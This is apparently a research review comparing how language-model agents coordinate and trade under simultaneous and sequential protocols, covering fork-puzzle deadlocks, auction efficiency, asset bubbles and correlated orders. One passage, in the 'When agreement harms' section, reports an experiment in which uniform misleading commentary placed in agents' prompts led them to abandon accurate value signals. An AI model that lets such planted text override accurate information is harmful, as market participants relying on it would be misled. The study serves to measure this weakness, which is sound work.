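| Agent | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, in turn | Meals per timestep, simultaneous | Meals per timestep, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.446 | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.455 | 0.078 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.437 | 0.112 |
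| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.271 | 0.093 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.146 | 0.057 |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% | 0.303 | 0.048 |

Moving in turn eliminated deadlock for three of the five language models and for the random agents. Each rate comes from only 20 or 30 episodes, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's deadlock rate under simultaneous moves runs from 11% to 47%, which includes the random agents' rate. But for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference between the protocols is far too large to be due to chance.

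Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 still failed when the diners moved in turn. Claude chose to wait on about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini, and its failed episodes consisted mostly of waiting and of grabs that achieved nothing until time ran out. Grok showed a milder version of the same pattern. This differs from the usual deadlock, in which every diner holds one fork and waits for another.

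Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the improvement in the other models to the schedule itself, which they say breaks the symmetry between the diners. The schedule can't be the whole explanation, because five diners who each took their left fork in turn would be just as stuck after five moves as if they had all done so at once. Taking turns gives the later diners a chance to notice that a neighbour has already taken a fork, but they still have to respond sensibly.

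The figures on meals are harder to interpret. Every agent produced fewer meals per timestep when moving in turn, but that may be largely because each timestep included fewer moves. In the paper's formal definition, all five diners act within each timestep, but in its discussion of the results, only one does. The random agents' results suggest that only one diner acted per timestep. These agents ignore what others do, yet their meals fell by about five-sixths, roughly what one would expect if they had a fifth as many moves.

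If so, each diner got six moves per episode when taking turns and thirty when moving simultaneously. Four of the five language models then ate more meals per decision when taking turns, with GPT-5.2 rising from 0.089 under simultaneous moves to 0.115. A limit of six moves each would also have made Claude's standoffs more likely to last until the episode ended.

Avoiding deadlock also took little skill when agents moved in turn. Random agents never deadlocked, but their rate of 0.048 means the whole table ate only about 1.4 meals per episode. This combination is hard to reconcile with the paper's rule that an episode also counts as a deadlock if time runs out before every diner has eaten its target number of meals.

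Simultaneous moves did not always lead to deadlock. Hasan and BusiReddyGari kept Gemini 2.5 Flash moving simultaneously and changed other parts of the set-up:

| Change | Deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Memory of the last three or five timesteps | 85% to 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Ten diners instead of five | 10% |
| Instruction to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% |
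| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| Instruction to wait sometimes before grabbing | 0% |
| Instruction that even-numbered diners grab right first and odd-numbered diners grab left first | 0% |

Most of the successful changes let identical agents behave differently from one another. The last instruction assigns them different first moves, and the instruction to wait spreads out their timing, much as staggering sales would in a falling market. One round of messages did little, because every diner announced its plan before hearing the others' plans. With three rounds, the diners could revise their plans after hearing one another.

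In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) found a similar pattern in teamwork. Eight agents built on GPT-4.1-mini worked on complex business tasks, and another language model graded their solutions on a scale from 0.25 to 1. When the agents worked in turn, each seeing what the previous ones had completed, they averaged 0.724. When they all decided at the same time, knowing only the roles taken on earlier tasks, they averaged 0.503, because several agents often took the same role. Having them announce their intentions simultaneously before deciding raised the average only to 0.510.

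Part of the advantage of taking turns in Dochkina's experiment may come from being able to read and improve on finished work, rather than from better coordination. Agents working at the same time all have to start from nothing.

In both the fork puzzle and a market, similar agents that move at the same time tend to reach for the same thing, whether a fork or the best bid in an order book.

The puzzle differs greatly from a market, however. The diners are told to avoid deadlock and maximise the group's meals, whereas traders compete. A seller who arrives late usually gets a worse price, while a diner with only one fork cannot eat. Diners also learn nothing about a fork's value from seeing someone else take it. The puzzle can therefore show the benefit of seeing earlier moves, but not the main danger predicted by theory, which is that later traders copy an early mistake.

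Claude's standoffs have a plausible counterpart in markets. If every trader waits for someone else to post the first offer, trading stops even though nobody has acted rashly.

### One economy under five market forms

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closest to the missing test because its language models trade. Four buyers value one unit of a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers can supply one unit each at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. A trade creates a surplus equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The largest possible total surplus is 120, from three trades with surpluses of 70, 45 and 5. At any price between 65 and 70, exactly three buyers and three sellers can trade without a loss, so this is the competitive price range.

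Each agent knows its own value or cost and the public results of earlier periods, but not the competitive range. Chupilkin ran this economy under five market forms with four model families. Each combination of form and family had ten markets of five periods, for a total of 1,000 market-periods. Efficiency is the share of the maximum possible surplus that the agents achieved.

| Market form | Who moves when | Efficiency | Trades per period |
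|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | All buyers and sellers submit sealed prices, then the program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive once each in random order, see the waiting offers, and accept one, post one or pass | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Posted offer | Sellers post prices, then all buyers choose simultaneously | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Posted bid | Buyers post prices, then all sellers choose simultaneously | 66.2% | 1.41 |
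| Bilateral bargaining | The program pairs buyers and sellers at random, each side makes one proposal, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask | 56.4% | 1.91 |

The protocols ranked differently on price than on efficiency. Prices were closest to the competitive range in bilateral bargaining, followed by the call market and then the double auction. They were well below the range in posted-offer markets and well above it in posted-bid markets. Bargaining scored well on price even though many worthwhile trades never happened, because the price measure covers only completed trades.

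For the question of timing, the important comparison is between the call market, where everyone moves simultaneously, and the continuous double auction, where agents move in turn. On average the call market was 17.1 percentage points more efficient. The results by model tell a less tidy story:

| Market form | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
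| Continuous double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| Posted offer | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Posted bid | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

Gemini accounts for nearly all of the average gap. Without it, the call market averages 84.8% and the double auction 83.6%. The two GPT models did somewhat better when moving simultaneously, while Claude did much better moving in turn. Each figure is based on only ten markets, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but Gemini's fall from 100% to 35% is hard to explain that way.

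Gemini's result is also the opposite of its result in the fork puzzle, where it deadlocked 90% of the time when moving simultaneously and never when moving in turn. This is probably because the two programs handle simultaneous moves differently. In the fork puzzle, the diners have to avoid blocking one another without help. In the call market, agents only have to state reasonable prices, and the program sorts them and finds the best matches. A simultaneous protocol can therefore be easy or hard for the same model, depending on how much of the coordination the program does.

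This is also why the call market and the double auction don't provide a clean test of timing. Double-auction traders must find their own partners, and a poor match can prevent a better one. If the buyer who values the good at 50 trades with the seller whose cost is 30, the other agents can still make two more trades, but the total surplus is at most 100 instead of 120. Mismatches like this probably explain why the double auction had almost as many trades as the call market but much less surplus.

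Chupilkin's double auction is also stricter than most, because each agent gets only one turn per period. The first agent finds no offers to accept and can only post a price that a later agent might accept. In Struski and colleagues' version, by contrast, a round can last up to 300 turns. Some of the inefficiency in Chupilkin's auction could therefore come from having a single chance rather than from acting in sequence. Chupilkin also reports that agents in the double auction asked for better prices, relative to their own values and costs, than agents in the call market, which is risky for a trader who can't try again.

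The two posted-price forms are more closely matched because they mirror each other and differ mainly in which side moves first. Their efficiency was nearly identical, but buyers received 83.7% of the surplus when sellers moved first and 14.3% when buyers did. At the middle of the competitive price range, buyers would receive about 48%. Moving first was therefore a large disadvantage, because the models posted prices that gave most of the surplus to the other side, even though naming a take-it-or-leave-it price might be expected to help the side that names it. The comparison doesn't show that timing alone caused this, since the side that moved first also set the price.

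The posted-offer market also has a version of the fork problem. All four buyers see the same list of prices and choose at once, and each seller has only one unit. If they all choose the cheapest seller, three of them can't buy anything that period. Chupilkin finds that posted-price markets lose efficiency mainly through missed trades, and such collisions may be part of the reason, though he doesn't report how many occurred. Letting the buyers choose one after another from the units still on sale would prevent the collisions and change very little else.

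### Separating timing from wording

Changing a protocol usually changes the question that the agent has to answer, as auctions show. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) has three LLM bidders compete for an item under two formats. In the sealed-bid format, all three bid simultaneously, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In the clock format, the price rises in steps of $0.50, and each remaining bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave. The winner pays the price at which the last rival left.

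The program doesn't tell bidders when others leave, so although the clock auction looks sequential, the only sign a bidder gets from its rivals is that the auction is still running. Bidders therefore have hardly any more information about their rivals than in the other format. If the models behave differently in the two formats, the most likely cause is that answering a series of yes-or-no questions is easier or harder for them than choosing a single number.

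*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* tests the effect of wording by telling bidders in a sealed-bid auction to think of their bid as the price at which they would drop out as the price rises on a clock. The auction's payments and timing stay the same, so any change in the bids comes from the wording. A trading experiment could use the same control by describing a simultaneous market to the agents as if they were acting in turn.

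A program can also keep the wording the same and change only what agents see. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the program calls two agents one after the other but withholds the first agent's message until the second has written its own. It withholds their actions in the same way.

The same technique would allow a direct test in a market. The program would call the agents in a random order under both protocols, with the same instructions, one decision each, and the same rules for matching orders. Under the sequential protocol, it would execute each order immediately and show the next agent the updated order book. Under the simultaneous protocol, it would show every agent the original book, hold their orders until all had answered, then execute them in the order of the calls. With enough repetitions to average out the models' randomness, any remaining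 difference would come from what the later agents saw.

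## How do language models trade when all orders arrive at once?

There is no direct comparison of the two protocols, so the next best evidence comes from markets that use only one of them. The main experiment on the simultaneous protocol follows a design that economists have used since the 1980s. In markets with this design, human traders often produce bubbles, in which the price rises far above the fundamental value and then collapses.

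### The bubble experiment

Henning and colleagues gave each trader 100 units of cash and four shares, and ran their call market for 30 periods. Each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 per period with equal probability, and cash earns 5%. A final buyback at 14 keeps the share's value constant. Unfilled orders expire at the end of each period.

The only reason to pay much more than 14 for a share is the hope of reselling it for more, and traders have plenty of cash to try. A trader who never trades ends up with about 618 in cash, enough to buy 44 shares at 14, although the market has only four shares per trader.

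The experiment had three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market. Five of the models date from 2024, and GPT-3.5 is older. For comparison, 342 people traded in 19 human-only markets.

| Traders | Average price | Lowest and highest price | Mean squared error | Variance of final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.65 | 13 and 20 | 0.54 | 26.2 |
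| GPT-4o | 14.94 | 14 and 20 | 0.79 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.43 | 7 and 20 | 3.10 | 45.6 |
| Mistral Large | 15.17 | 12 and 20 | 5.69 | 50.0 |
| Grok-2 | 18.17 | 14 and 22 | 17.33 | 39.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.48 | 14 and 20 | 26.37 | 30.4 |
| People | 31.31 | 12 and 102 | 429.80 | not reported |

The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the price and 14. Prices in the human markets were typically about 21 away from 14, and GPT-4o's were less than 1 away. The figure for GPT-3.5 is probably a mistake, because the reported average and spread of its prices imply an error of about 7. Either way, no model produced bubbles close to the size of the human ones.

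All six models made much smaller errors than people, and Claude and GPT-4o made hardly any. Henning and colleagues describe the models as generally "textbook-rational", but their own classification puts only those two in that group. Grok-2 and Mistral each produced a small bubble and a crash, and Mistral's price fell below 14 in the final rounds. In the GPT-3.5 markets, the price rose steadily and trading almost stopped towards the end. In the Gemini markets, the price dropped well below value before it recovered.

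The researchers also ran three mixed markets, each with four copies of every model. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third had a noticeable bubble with a lower peak than the human average. The set-up was identical each time, so the models' randomness and the dividend draws were enough to determine whether a bubble formed.

### Did the models really trade alike?

Henning and colleagues also conclude that the models' strategies varied less than people's, based on the variance of traders' final wealth. GPT-4o had the lowest variance, 22.8, which means its traders typically finished within about 5 units of their average. Someone who never traded would have finished with roughly 674 units.

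The low variance in final wealth is partly a result of the price staying near value, so it can't show on its own that the agents used similar strategies. When a share costs 14, it earns the same on average as 14 in cash, so an agent that buys every period and one that never trades should end up about equally rich. When people pay 40 for a share that they must return for 14, the same difference in behaviour makes some of them much poorer. Comparing the agents' orders, which the program records, would be a better test.

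When each agent forecast the price ten periods ahead, five of the six models predicted too high on average, which suggests another reason for caution. GPT-4o's average forecast was 17.06, about 2 too high. Even some agents that kept the price near 14 expected a mild boom, though they didn't bid enough to cause one.

### Do newer models repeat the result?

In contrast, *Dissecting AI Trading* reports bubbles and price patterns like those of human experiments in a very similar market. It keeps the same starting cash and shares, dividends and value of 14, but shortens the market to 20 periods and uses 14 newer models. During bubbles, the agents' written reasoning included plans to follow the trend and to ride the bubble. Prompts that suppressed such tendencies made the bubbles smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made the bubbles larger.

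The contrast with Henning and colleagues' result could come from the newer models or from the remaining differences in design. Running the 2024 models in the new program would help separate these explanations.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a different simultaneous market, where agents submit price forecasts instead of orders. Six agents each predict the next period's price without seeing one another's predictions, and the program then sets the current price at

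price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% the interest rate. The fundamental value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. An agent that raises its forecast by 10 raises the price by about 1.6, and every agent has the same influence. Agents earn up to 1,300 per period for accurate forecasts and nothing if they miss by more than about 7.

The researchers count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times the value, for at least three periods. With six copies of one model in each market, the models fell into three groups:

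- o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B produced a bubble every time, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of its runs. Five of the six human markets in the original experiment had one.
- GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at or very near 60.
- The other seven, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Mini, produced no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles need moderately capable models, because weak models don't extrapolate trends aggressively enough to start a bubble and strong models work out the asset's value. When they switched off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning and changed nothing else, its bubbles disappeared.

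However, strong models didn't keep mixed markets stable. In a market of six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own, a bubble formed in about half of 50 runs. The researchers also placed either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Each strong model began by predicting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend.

The switch made sense for the individual agent. If five agents forecast 300 and one forecasts the true value of 60, the price is about 250 and the accurate agent earns nothing. Yet if all six had forecast 60, each could have earned close to 1,300 per period, whereas the Qwen agents in these markets averaged about 400. This is a coordination failure in the strict sense. No agent could see another's current forecast, but past prices were enough to lead the agents away from the better outcome.

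Henning and colleagues' finding therefore holds for some later models but not others. Saxena and colleagues cite two more studies that broadly agree with it. In one, older models were less prone to bubbles than people, and in the other, newer reasoning models traded on value. The evidence no longer supports a general claim that language models calm a simultaneous market.

### Which orders set the price?

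In the linear price model, every simultaneous order of the same size has the same effect. A call market instead sets the price at which the most shares can trade. Suppose three buyers want three shares each, at limits of $16, $15 and $14, and three sellers offer two shares at $13, three at $14 and four at $15. Six shares can trade at $15 and only five at $14, so the price is $15.

Removing either of the two higher bids lowers the price to $14, while removing the lowest bid or either of the two lower offers leaves it at $15. Removing the offer at $15 creates a tie between $14 and $15 that the clearing formula doesn't resolve. So even when trading is simultaneous, a few orders can have most of the influence over the price, and which ones they are depends on all the others.

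Henning and colleagues do not report which orders were pivotal, although a replacement test on a single round would need no new model calls. The nearest published evidence is in *Dissecting AI Trading*, which reports that the gap between bids and offers in one period helped predict the later price change. This suggests that the overall balance of orders mattered, but it doesn't show whether a few agents usually tipped that balance.

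### When agreement helps

Ross and colleagues study what happens as language models replace uninformed "noise traders", which buy and sell random amounts. Participants trade one asset over 100 rounds. Its value starts at $100, jumps to $120 in round 33 and drops to $90 in round 66. All participants other than the noise traders are copies of one language model. Each copy receives recent prices, its own holdings and a slightly inaccurate signal of the asset's value.

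This market is also simultaneous, but a market maker trades with everyone at a fixed spread of 0.5% around the current price, so buyers and sellers don't need to find one another as they do in a call market. If the spread were divided evenly, the market maker would buy at $99.75 and sell at $100.25 when the price is $100. The program then moves the price by δ times the net volume per agent, where δ is the price impact.

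This arrangement removes one penalty for acting alike. In an order book, the tenth buyer in a rush pays more than the first, but here all ten pay the same quote and the price changes only in the next round.

The researchers replaced noise traders with language models in stages and measured the average distance between price and value. For all three models tested, this error fell at every stage. They then estimated each model's gap sensitivity, λ, the number of extra shares it orders for each extra dollar of difference between price and value.

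| Model | Score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test | Gap sensitivity | Price error with no noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 72.4% | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 1.15 | $2.10 |

The model that traded most aggressively on mispricing left the smallest pricing error. Ross and colleagues call the relationship nearly perfect, but it is based on only three models. The test was also easy because each agent received both the price and an estimate of the value and only had to compare them.

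The program moves the price in proportion to net orders, so the price should move most just after the two jumps in value, when net orders should be largest. Gemini's sensitivity implies an order of about 30 shares per agent when a $20 gap opens and about 45 when the gap is $30. All the copies respond to the same gap at once, so no single agent matters more than the others at those moments.

### When agreement harms

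The same uniform response becomes a problem when the information is wrong. In a second experiment, every agent received eight market comments each round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the hostile version, all eight claimed that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower estimate. If the signal showed $100, an agent that believed the comments would put the value at about $77 to $80 and sell at $90, when it should buy.

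The models still tracked value better than noise traders did when the commentary was neutral. With hostile commentary, the error grew as more models joined, and in markets without noise traders it reached five to seven times the error in a market of only noise traders. Each condition had three runs.

The comparison favors noise traders, because they don't read commentary and so can't be misled by it. The experiment shows that the models will give up a mostly accurate signal when every comment in the prompt contradicts it. Lopez-Lira found a similar tendency in his simulated market, where agents stuck to their assigned strategies even when this lost them money.

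The shared commentary is the key factor here, much as the outdated price was in the linear model, and testing one order at a time would miss it.

A thin market, with a large δ, should be another condition in which agreement does harm. If every agent is a copy of the same model and orders λ shares per dollar of gap, the price rule gives

new gap = old gap × (1 − δλ).

For Gemini (λ = 1.51), the price starts to overshoot when δ exceeds 0.66, and the swings grow from round to round when δ exceeds 1.32. For Sonnet, the thresholds are 0.87 and 1.74. Once δ is above about 0.75, Sonnet, the cautious model, closes the gap faster than Gemini, the aggressive one, which reverses the ranking in the table. Ross and colleagues define thin markets but report no comparison between thin and deep ones, so these results are predictions from their formula. Real agents might trade less once they noticed the price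 swinging, or run out of cash or shares.

### Do better models make the market riskier?

The title of Ross and colleagues' paper, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, depends on three linked claims: that more capable models behave more alike, that similar behaviour creates a risk that adding agents can't remove, and that this risk makes markets worse.

To test the first claim, the researchers gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's orders that the gap explained and measured how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of models. The remainders matched more closely for more capable pairs. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

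The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 separate observations would be, because they come from only seven models and one unusual model affects six pairs. Part of the pattern may also reflect how consistently each model answers. A weak model that answers partly at random will match other models less well, even if it would otherwise give the same answers. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per scenario, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

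The second claim is arithmetic. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average order among N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second doesn't. In the experiment, the variance for one model was 0.021 and the lower limit for a large group was 0.010, so diversification could remove only about half of the variance. A higher correlation doesn't always raise this limit, because a more capable model may also have a smaller σ². Whether better models have more shared risk depends on whether correlation rises proportionally faster than σ² falls.

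The third claim has the least support. With accurate information, the most capable of the three models left the largest error, as the title suggests. But Ross and colleagues attribute this to that model's smaller orders, an explanation that doesn't involve correlation. All three models also made the market more accurate than noise traders did.

With hostile commentary, the share of orders that pushed the price towards value was 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, which again puts the most capable model last. (The description of this test names the Gemini model as 2.0 Flash rather than Flash Lite.) These percentages are hard to interpret because a score near 50% could mean either confusion or firm belief in a false estimate. Suppose all agents believe the asset is worth $78 when it is worth $100, and the price settles around $78. They sell slightly above $78 and buy slightly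 below it, so about half of their orders push the price towards $100 by accident.

The "can" in the title is justified in that agents useful with good information became harmful with bad information. Testing the stronger claim, that greater capability raises market risk by making agents more alike, requires changing the correlation between agents while keeping their gap sensitivity the same.

Saxena and colleagues provide separate evidence for the weaker claim. Placed among five Qwen3-14B agents, Gemini 3 Flash earned an average of 536 per period and GPT-5 Mini earned 320. Gemini earned more by predicting what the other agents would predict. This also made the price swings larger, whereas GPT-5 Mini dampened them.

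### Two earlier simulators

Two earlier simulators gathered orders before executing them, but neither cleared them all at a single price. Lopez-Lira's market uses a mixed protocol in which agents decide simultaneously, and the program then executes their orders one at a time in an order book that carries over between rounds.

Lopez-Lira tested whether eight agents built on GPT-4o could correct a wrong opening price. The asset was worth $28. When the market opened at $14, the price rose towards $28 within 15 rounds, but when it opened at $56, the price stayed far too high. He suggests that the agents correct undervaluation better than overvaluation.

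The mix of agents may explain this asymmetry just as well. Two of the eight had instructions to be optimistic and to believe that the higher dividend, $2.40, had an 80% to 90% chance of being paid, which makes a share worth $40 to $44 at 5% interest. None had instructions to be pessimistic. An opening price of $14 is below every reasonable estimate of value, while an opening price of $56 has to fall only to the low forties before the optimists want to buy. The outcome can also vary. The speculator's market described earlier also opened at $56 but traded at $28 in its first round.

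The published results don't show which orders moved the price most. The two market makers probably had a large effect, because their instructions required them to quote within 1% to 3% of the current price. If that price is already too high or too low, the rule carries the error into the next round.

*Simulating Financial Market via Large Language Model based Agents* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes ASFM, a simulator with 11 invented companies and four types of investor. Each day starts with a simultaneous stage. The program gathers all orders, matches the highest bid with the lowest offer at the average of the two prices, then moves on to the next pair, so different pairs can trade at different prices. In the second stage, it shows the unmatched orders to the agents, which may place new ones. Agents can therefore respond to one another's orders on the same day. ASFM thus combines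 simultaneous and sequential protocols, and its daily results don't separate the two stages.

One of its tests bears directly on agreement. When all agents received the same simple instructions in place of their four investor profiles, daily life in the market became much quieter:

| Measure | Four investor types | Same simple instructions | All aggressive investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 1,855 | 320 | 3,837 |
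| Share of orders executed | 17.3% | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| Turnover | 62.3% | 10.1% | 168.9% |
| Volatility | 1.45% | 0.37% | 2.68% |

Gao and colleagues attribute the quiet market to identical agents wanting to be on the same side and finding no one to trade with. That can explain only part of the change. The share of orders executed fell by about a fifth, while the number of orders fell by more than four-fifths, so the main reason is that agents with the simple instructions placed far fewer orders. A shared strategy also doesn't always make a market calm. In a market of only aggressive investors, agents had the lowest execution rate in the table, which fits the idea of crowding onto one side, but they traded the most and moved prices the most.

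Gao and colleagues also varied how much money agents started with. After 30 trading days, those that started with more had generally earned lower returns, which the researchers attribute to large orders struggling to find enough counterparties. They didn't measure how far those orders moved the price, so the test can't show whether the largest traders were pivotal.

In such experiments, the price rule determines how agreement among agents affects the price. If every agent in Ross and colleagues' market wants to buy, the market maker sells to all of them and the price jumps. In ASFM, the same agreement leaves no sellers, so no trades take place and the closing price, an average of the day's trades, cannot reflect the demand. Low volatility in a simulator like ASFM may therefore hide one-sided demand that would move the price sharply in a market with a market maker.

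## How do language models trade when they act one at a time?

In a sequential market, whether early or late decisions carry the most risk depends on whether later agents follow earlier ones or correct them. The experiments below show how language models in such markets respond to earlier agents' actions, but none reran the same market with simultaneous moves.

### A market that people solve in a few rounds

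In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published experiments in which people who knew only their own values or costs reached the competitive price by trading. Struski and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with language models. Eleven buyers value a good at $0.75 to $3.25, in steps of 25 cents, and eleven sellers have costs over the same range. At $2.00, exactly six buyers and six sellers can trade without a loss, so the competitive outcome is six trades at that price. Each agent is told its own value or cost, the best bid and ask, and the history of all offers, but not the competitive price.

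Those six trades create a total surplus of $7.50. The sixth adds nothing because its buyer and seller both have a limit of $2.00, so five trades between the right agents can capture the whole surplus.

The researchers ran ten five-round markets for each model. The table converts their measure of price dispersion into dollars, showing how far trades typically were from $2.00.

| Traders | Trades, round 1 | Trades, round 5 | Distance from $2.00, round 1 | Distance from $2.00, round 5 | Surplus captured, round 1 | Surplus captured, round 5 |
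|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 4.1 | $0.49 | $0.56 | 83% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 | $0.40 | $0.31 | 47% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 | 6.2 | $0.55 | $0.23 | 79% | 91% |
| People (Smith) | 5 | 6 | $0.24 | $0.07 | not reported | not reported |

Only GPT-5.4 mini's prices moved clearly closer to the competitive price of $2.00 over the five rounds, and in the last round they were about as far from it as people's prices were in the first. The human figures appear to come from a single session, so they are a rough standard, but all three models fell far short of it.

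Most of the trouble came from how the agents bargained. They usually improved on the best offer by one cent, the smallest step that would make their own offer the best. GPT-5.4 agents rarely accepted an offer until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. Closing a $1 gap in one-cent steps takes about 100 turns, and a round has at most 300, so a market that starts each trade with a $1 gap has time for only about three trades. In the fourth round, GPT-5.4 agents averaged 2.2 trades and captured 36% of the surplus. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer round might have produced more trades.

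An agent that expects someone else to give way has good reason to hold out for a better price. When all the agents hold out, profitable trades don't happen, which is close to a coordination failure. Claude Opus 4.5's agents got stuck in a similar way in the fork puzzle, though they mostly waited, whereas GPT-5.4's agents kept making tiny improvements.

Gemini agents were more willing to settle than GPT-5.4 agents and accepted offers across gaps of about 50 cents. They completed more trades, but at scattered prices. In the GPT-5.4 mini markets, buyers and sellers behaved differently even though the market was symmetric. More than 90% of the sellers' improvements were one cent, while nearly 40% of the buyers' were larger than 25 cents. The buyers' bigger concessions may explain why the average price stayed above $2.00 in every round.

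The smallest model therefore produced the most efficient markets, but Struski and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size.

### The first offer

The agent that opens the market has no earlier offer to guide it, and the profit these agents sought varied widely between runs. Opening offers from the other side varied much less. Struski and colleagues call this anchoring, which means relying too heavily on the first number seen.

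The program rejects any offer that doesn't improve on the best one from the same side, so the first offer constrains later offers on its own side but not on the other. For example, a buyer who sees an opening ask of $3.00 can still start with a low bid and raise it later.

In all but one run with GPT-5.4 agents, the first agent to answer from the other side of the market offered exactly its own limit price, which left it no profit if someone accepted. In the remaining run, the other side accepted the opening offer immediately. In some runs with GPT-5.4 mini, the agent that opened the market offered its limit price instead, and the other side tried to make a profit.

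An invented example shows how such a reply can limit the price of the first trade. A seller with a cost of $1.50 opens at $3.00, and a buyer who values the good at $2.50 answers with a bid of $2.50. Bids can only rise until a trade occurs, so the first trade cannot happen below $2.50. If instead a buyer opens at $0.90 and a seller with a cost of $1.25 answers with an ask of $1.25, the first trade cannot happen above $1.25, because asks can only fall. In this example, the program's random choice of who goes first moves the first price from well above the competitive level to well below it.

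GPT-5.4's results are consistent with this. Its average price in the first round was exactly $2.00, but individual trades were typically 40 cents away from that, as we would expect if some runs started high and others low. The averages can't confirm that explanation, because ordinary variation within each run could produce the same figures.

This is the clearest evidence so far that an early decision by a language model can steer a sequential market. But it comes from only ten runs per model, and the researchers did not rerun the market with a different first offer. They also don't show how long the first offer's influence lasts, though it could last a while because the prompt includes every past offer.

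The size of the first offer may also affect replies less than the word "anchoring" implies. A bid at the buyer's limit that doesn't lead to a trade must be below the ask, so the GPT-5.4 agents that answered this way probably faced offers they could not profitably accept. They may have gone straight to their limits because no trade was available, and might have done the same whether the ask was $2.80 or $3.20. A replacement test could settle this by setting the first offer at several levels and recording the replies. The test should also replace the reply, which in the example affects the price at least as much as the opening offer does. A buyer that answered $3.00 with a bid of $1.50 would have left room for a first trade near $2.00.

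### Which agents choose to trade

Every agent in that auction had a reason to trade. In Li and Bandyopadhyay's market, an agent can also choose not to trade, and its choice depends heavily on its model and on how the news is worded.

The market has 15 agents. Five run Llama 3.1 8B, five run Qwen 2.5 7B and five run Mistral 7B, all small models by current standards. The agents act in turn for 25 rounds. Each starts with about 1,000 in cash, up to five shares and a mandate such as preserving capital or trading opportunistically. Partway through, the program adds a company announcement to the prompts. The researchers ran 30 matched pairs of markets that differed only in the wording of that announcement.

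One announcement reported that a company was laying off 20% of its staff. The factual version listed the main facts, and the explanatory version added likely consequences and descriptions of how traders had reacted. Each model had 150 decisions to make in the round of the announcement:

| Model | Traded, factual text | Buys and sells | Traded, explanatory text | Buys and sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
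| Mistral | 14.0% | 21 and 0 | 74.7% | 112 and 0 |
| Qwen | 48.0% | 5 and 67 | 40.0% | 9 and 51 |
| Llama | 18.0% | 7 and 20 | 15.3% | 4 and 19 |

Sell orders outnumbered buy orders by 54 with the factual text, but buy orders outnumbered sell orders by 55 with the explanatory text. The balance changed because Mistral agents, which only ever bought, started trading in large numbers, while none of the models switched sides. Mistral made up a third of the agents in both cases, but its share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. The number of models in a market is therefore a poor guide to how varied its orders will be.

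Markets with only one model were more one-sided than mixed markets, which usually had both buy and sell orders. After an announcement that a company would issue new shares, 30 all-Mistral markets produced 159 buy orders and no sell orders over three rounds, while 30 all-Qwen markets produced 215 sell orders and no buy orders. The agents couldn't exchange messages and the price hardly moved, so these one-sided orders are strong evidence of correlated trading.

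However, agents that place identical orders may still hold different opinions. A human reader classified the reasons that ten Mistral agents gave for holding after the share announcement and judged seven of them pessimistic. Mistral agents with a mandate to preserve capital never traded in that round, while opportunistic ones traded in 26 of 41 cases. At least part of Mistral's unanimity may therefore come from pessimistic agents holding instead of selling. The sample is small, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its decision.

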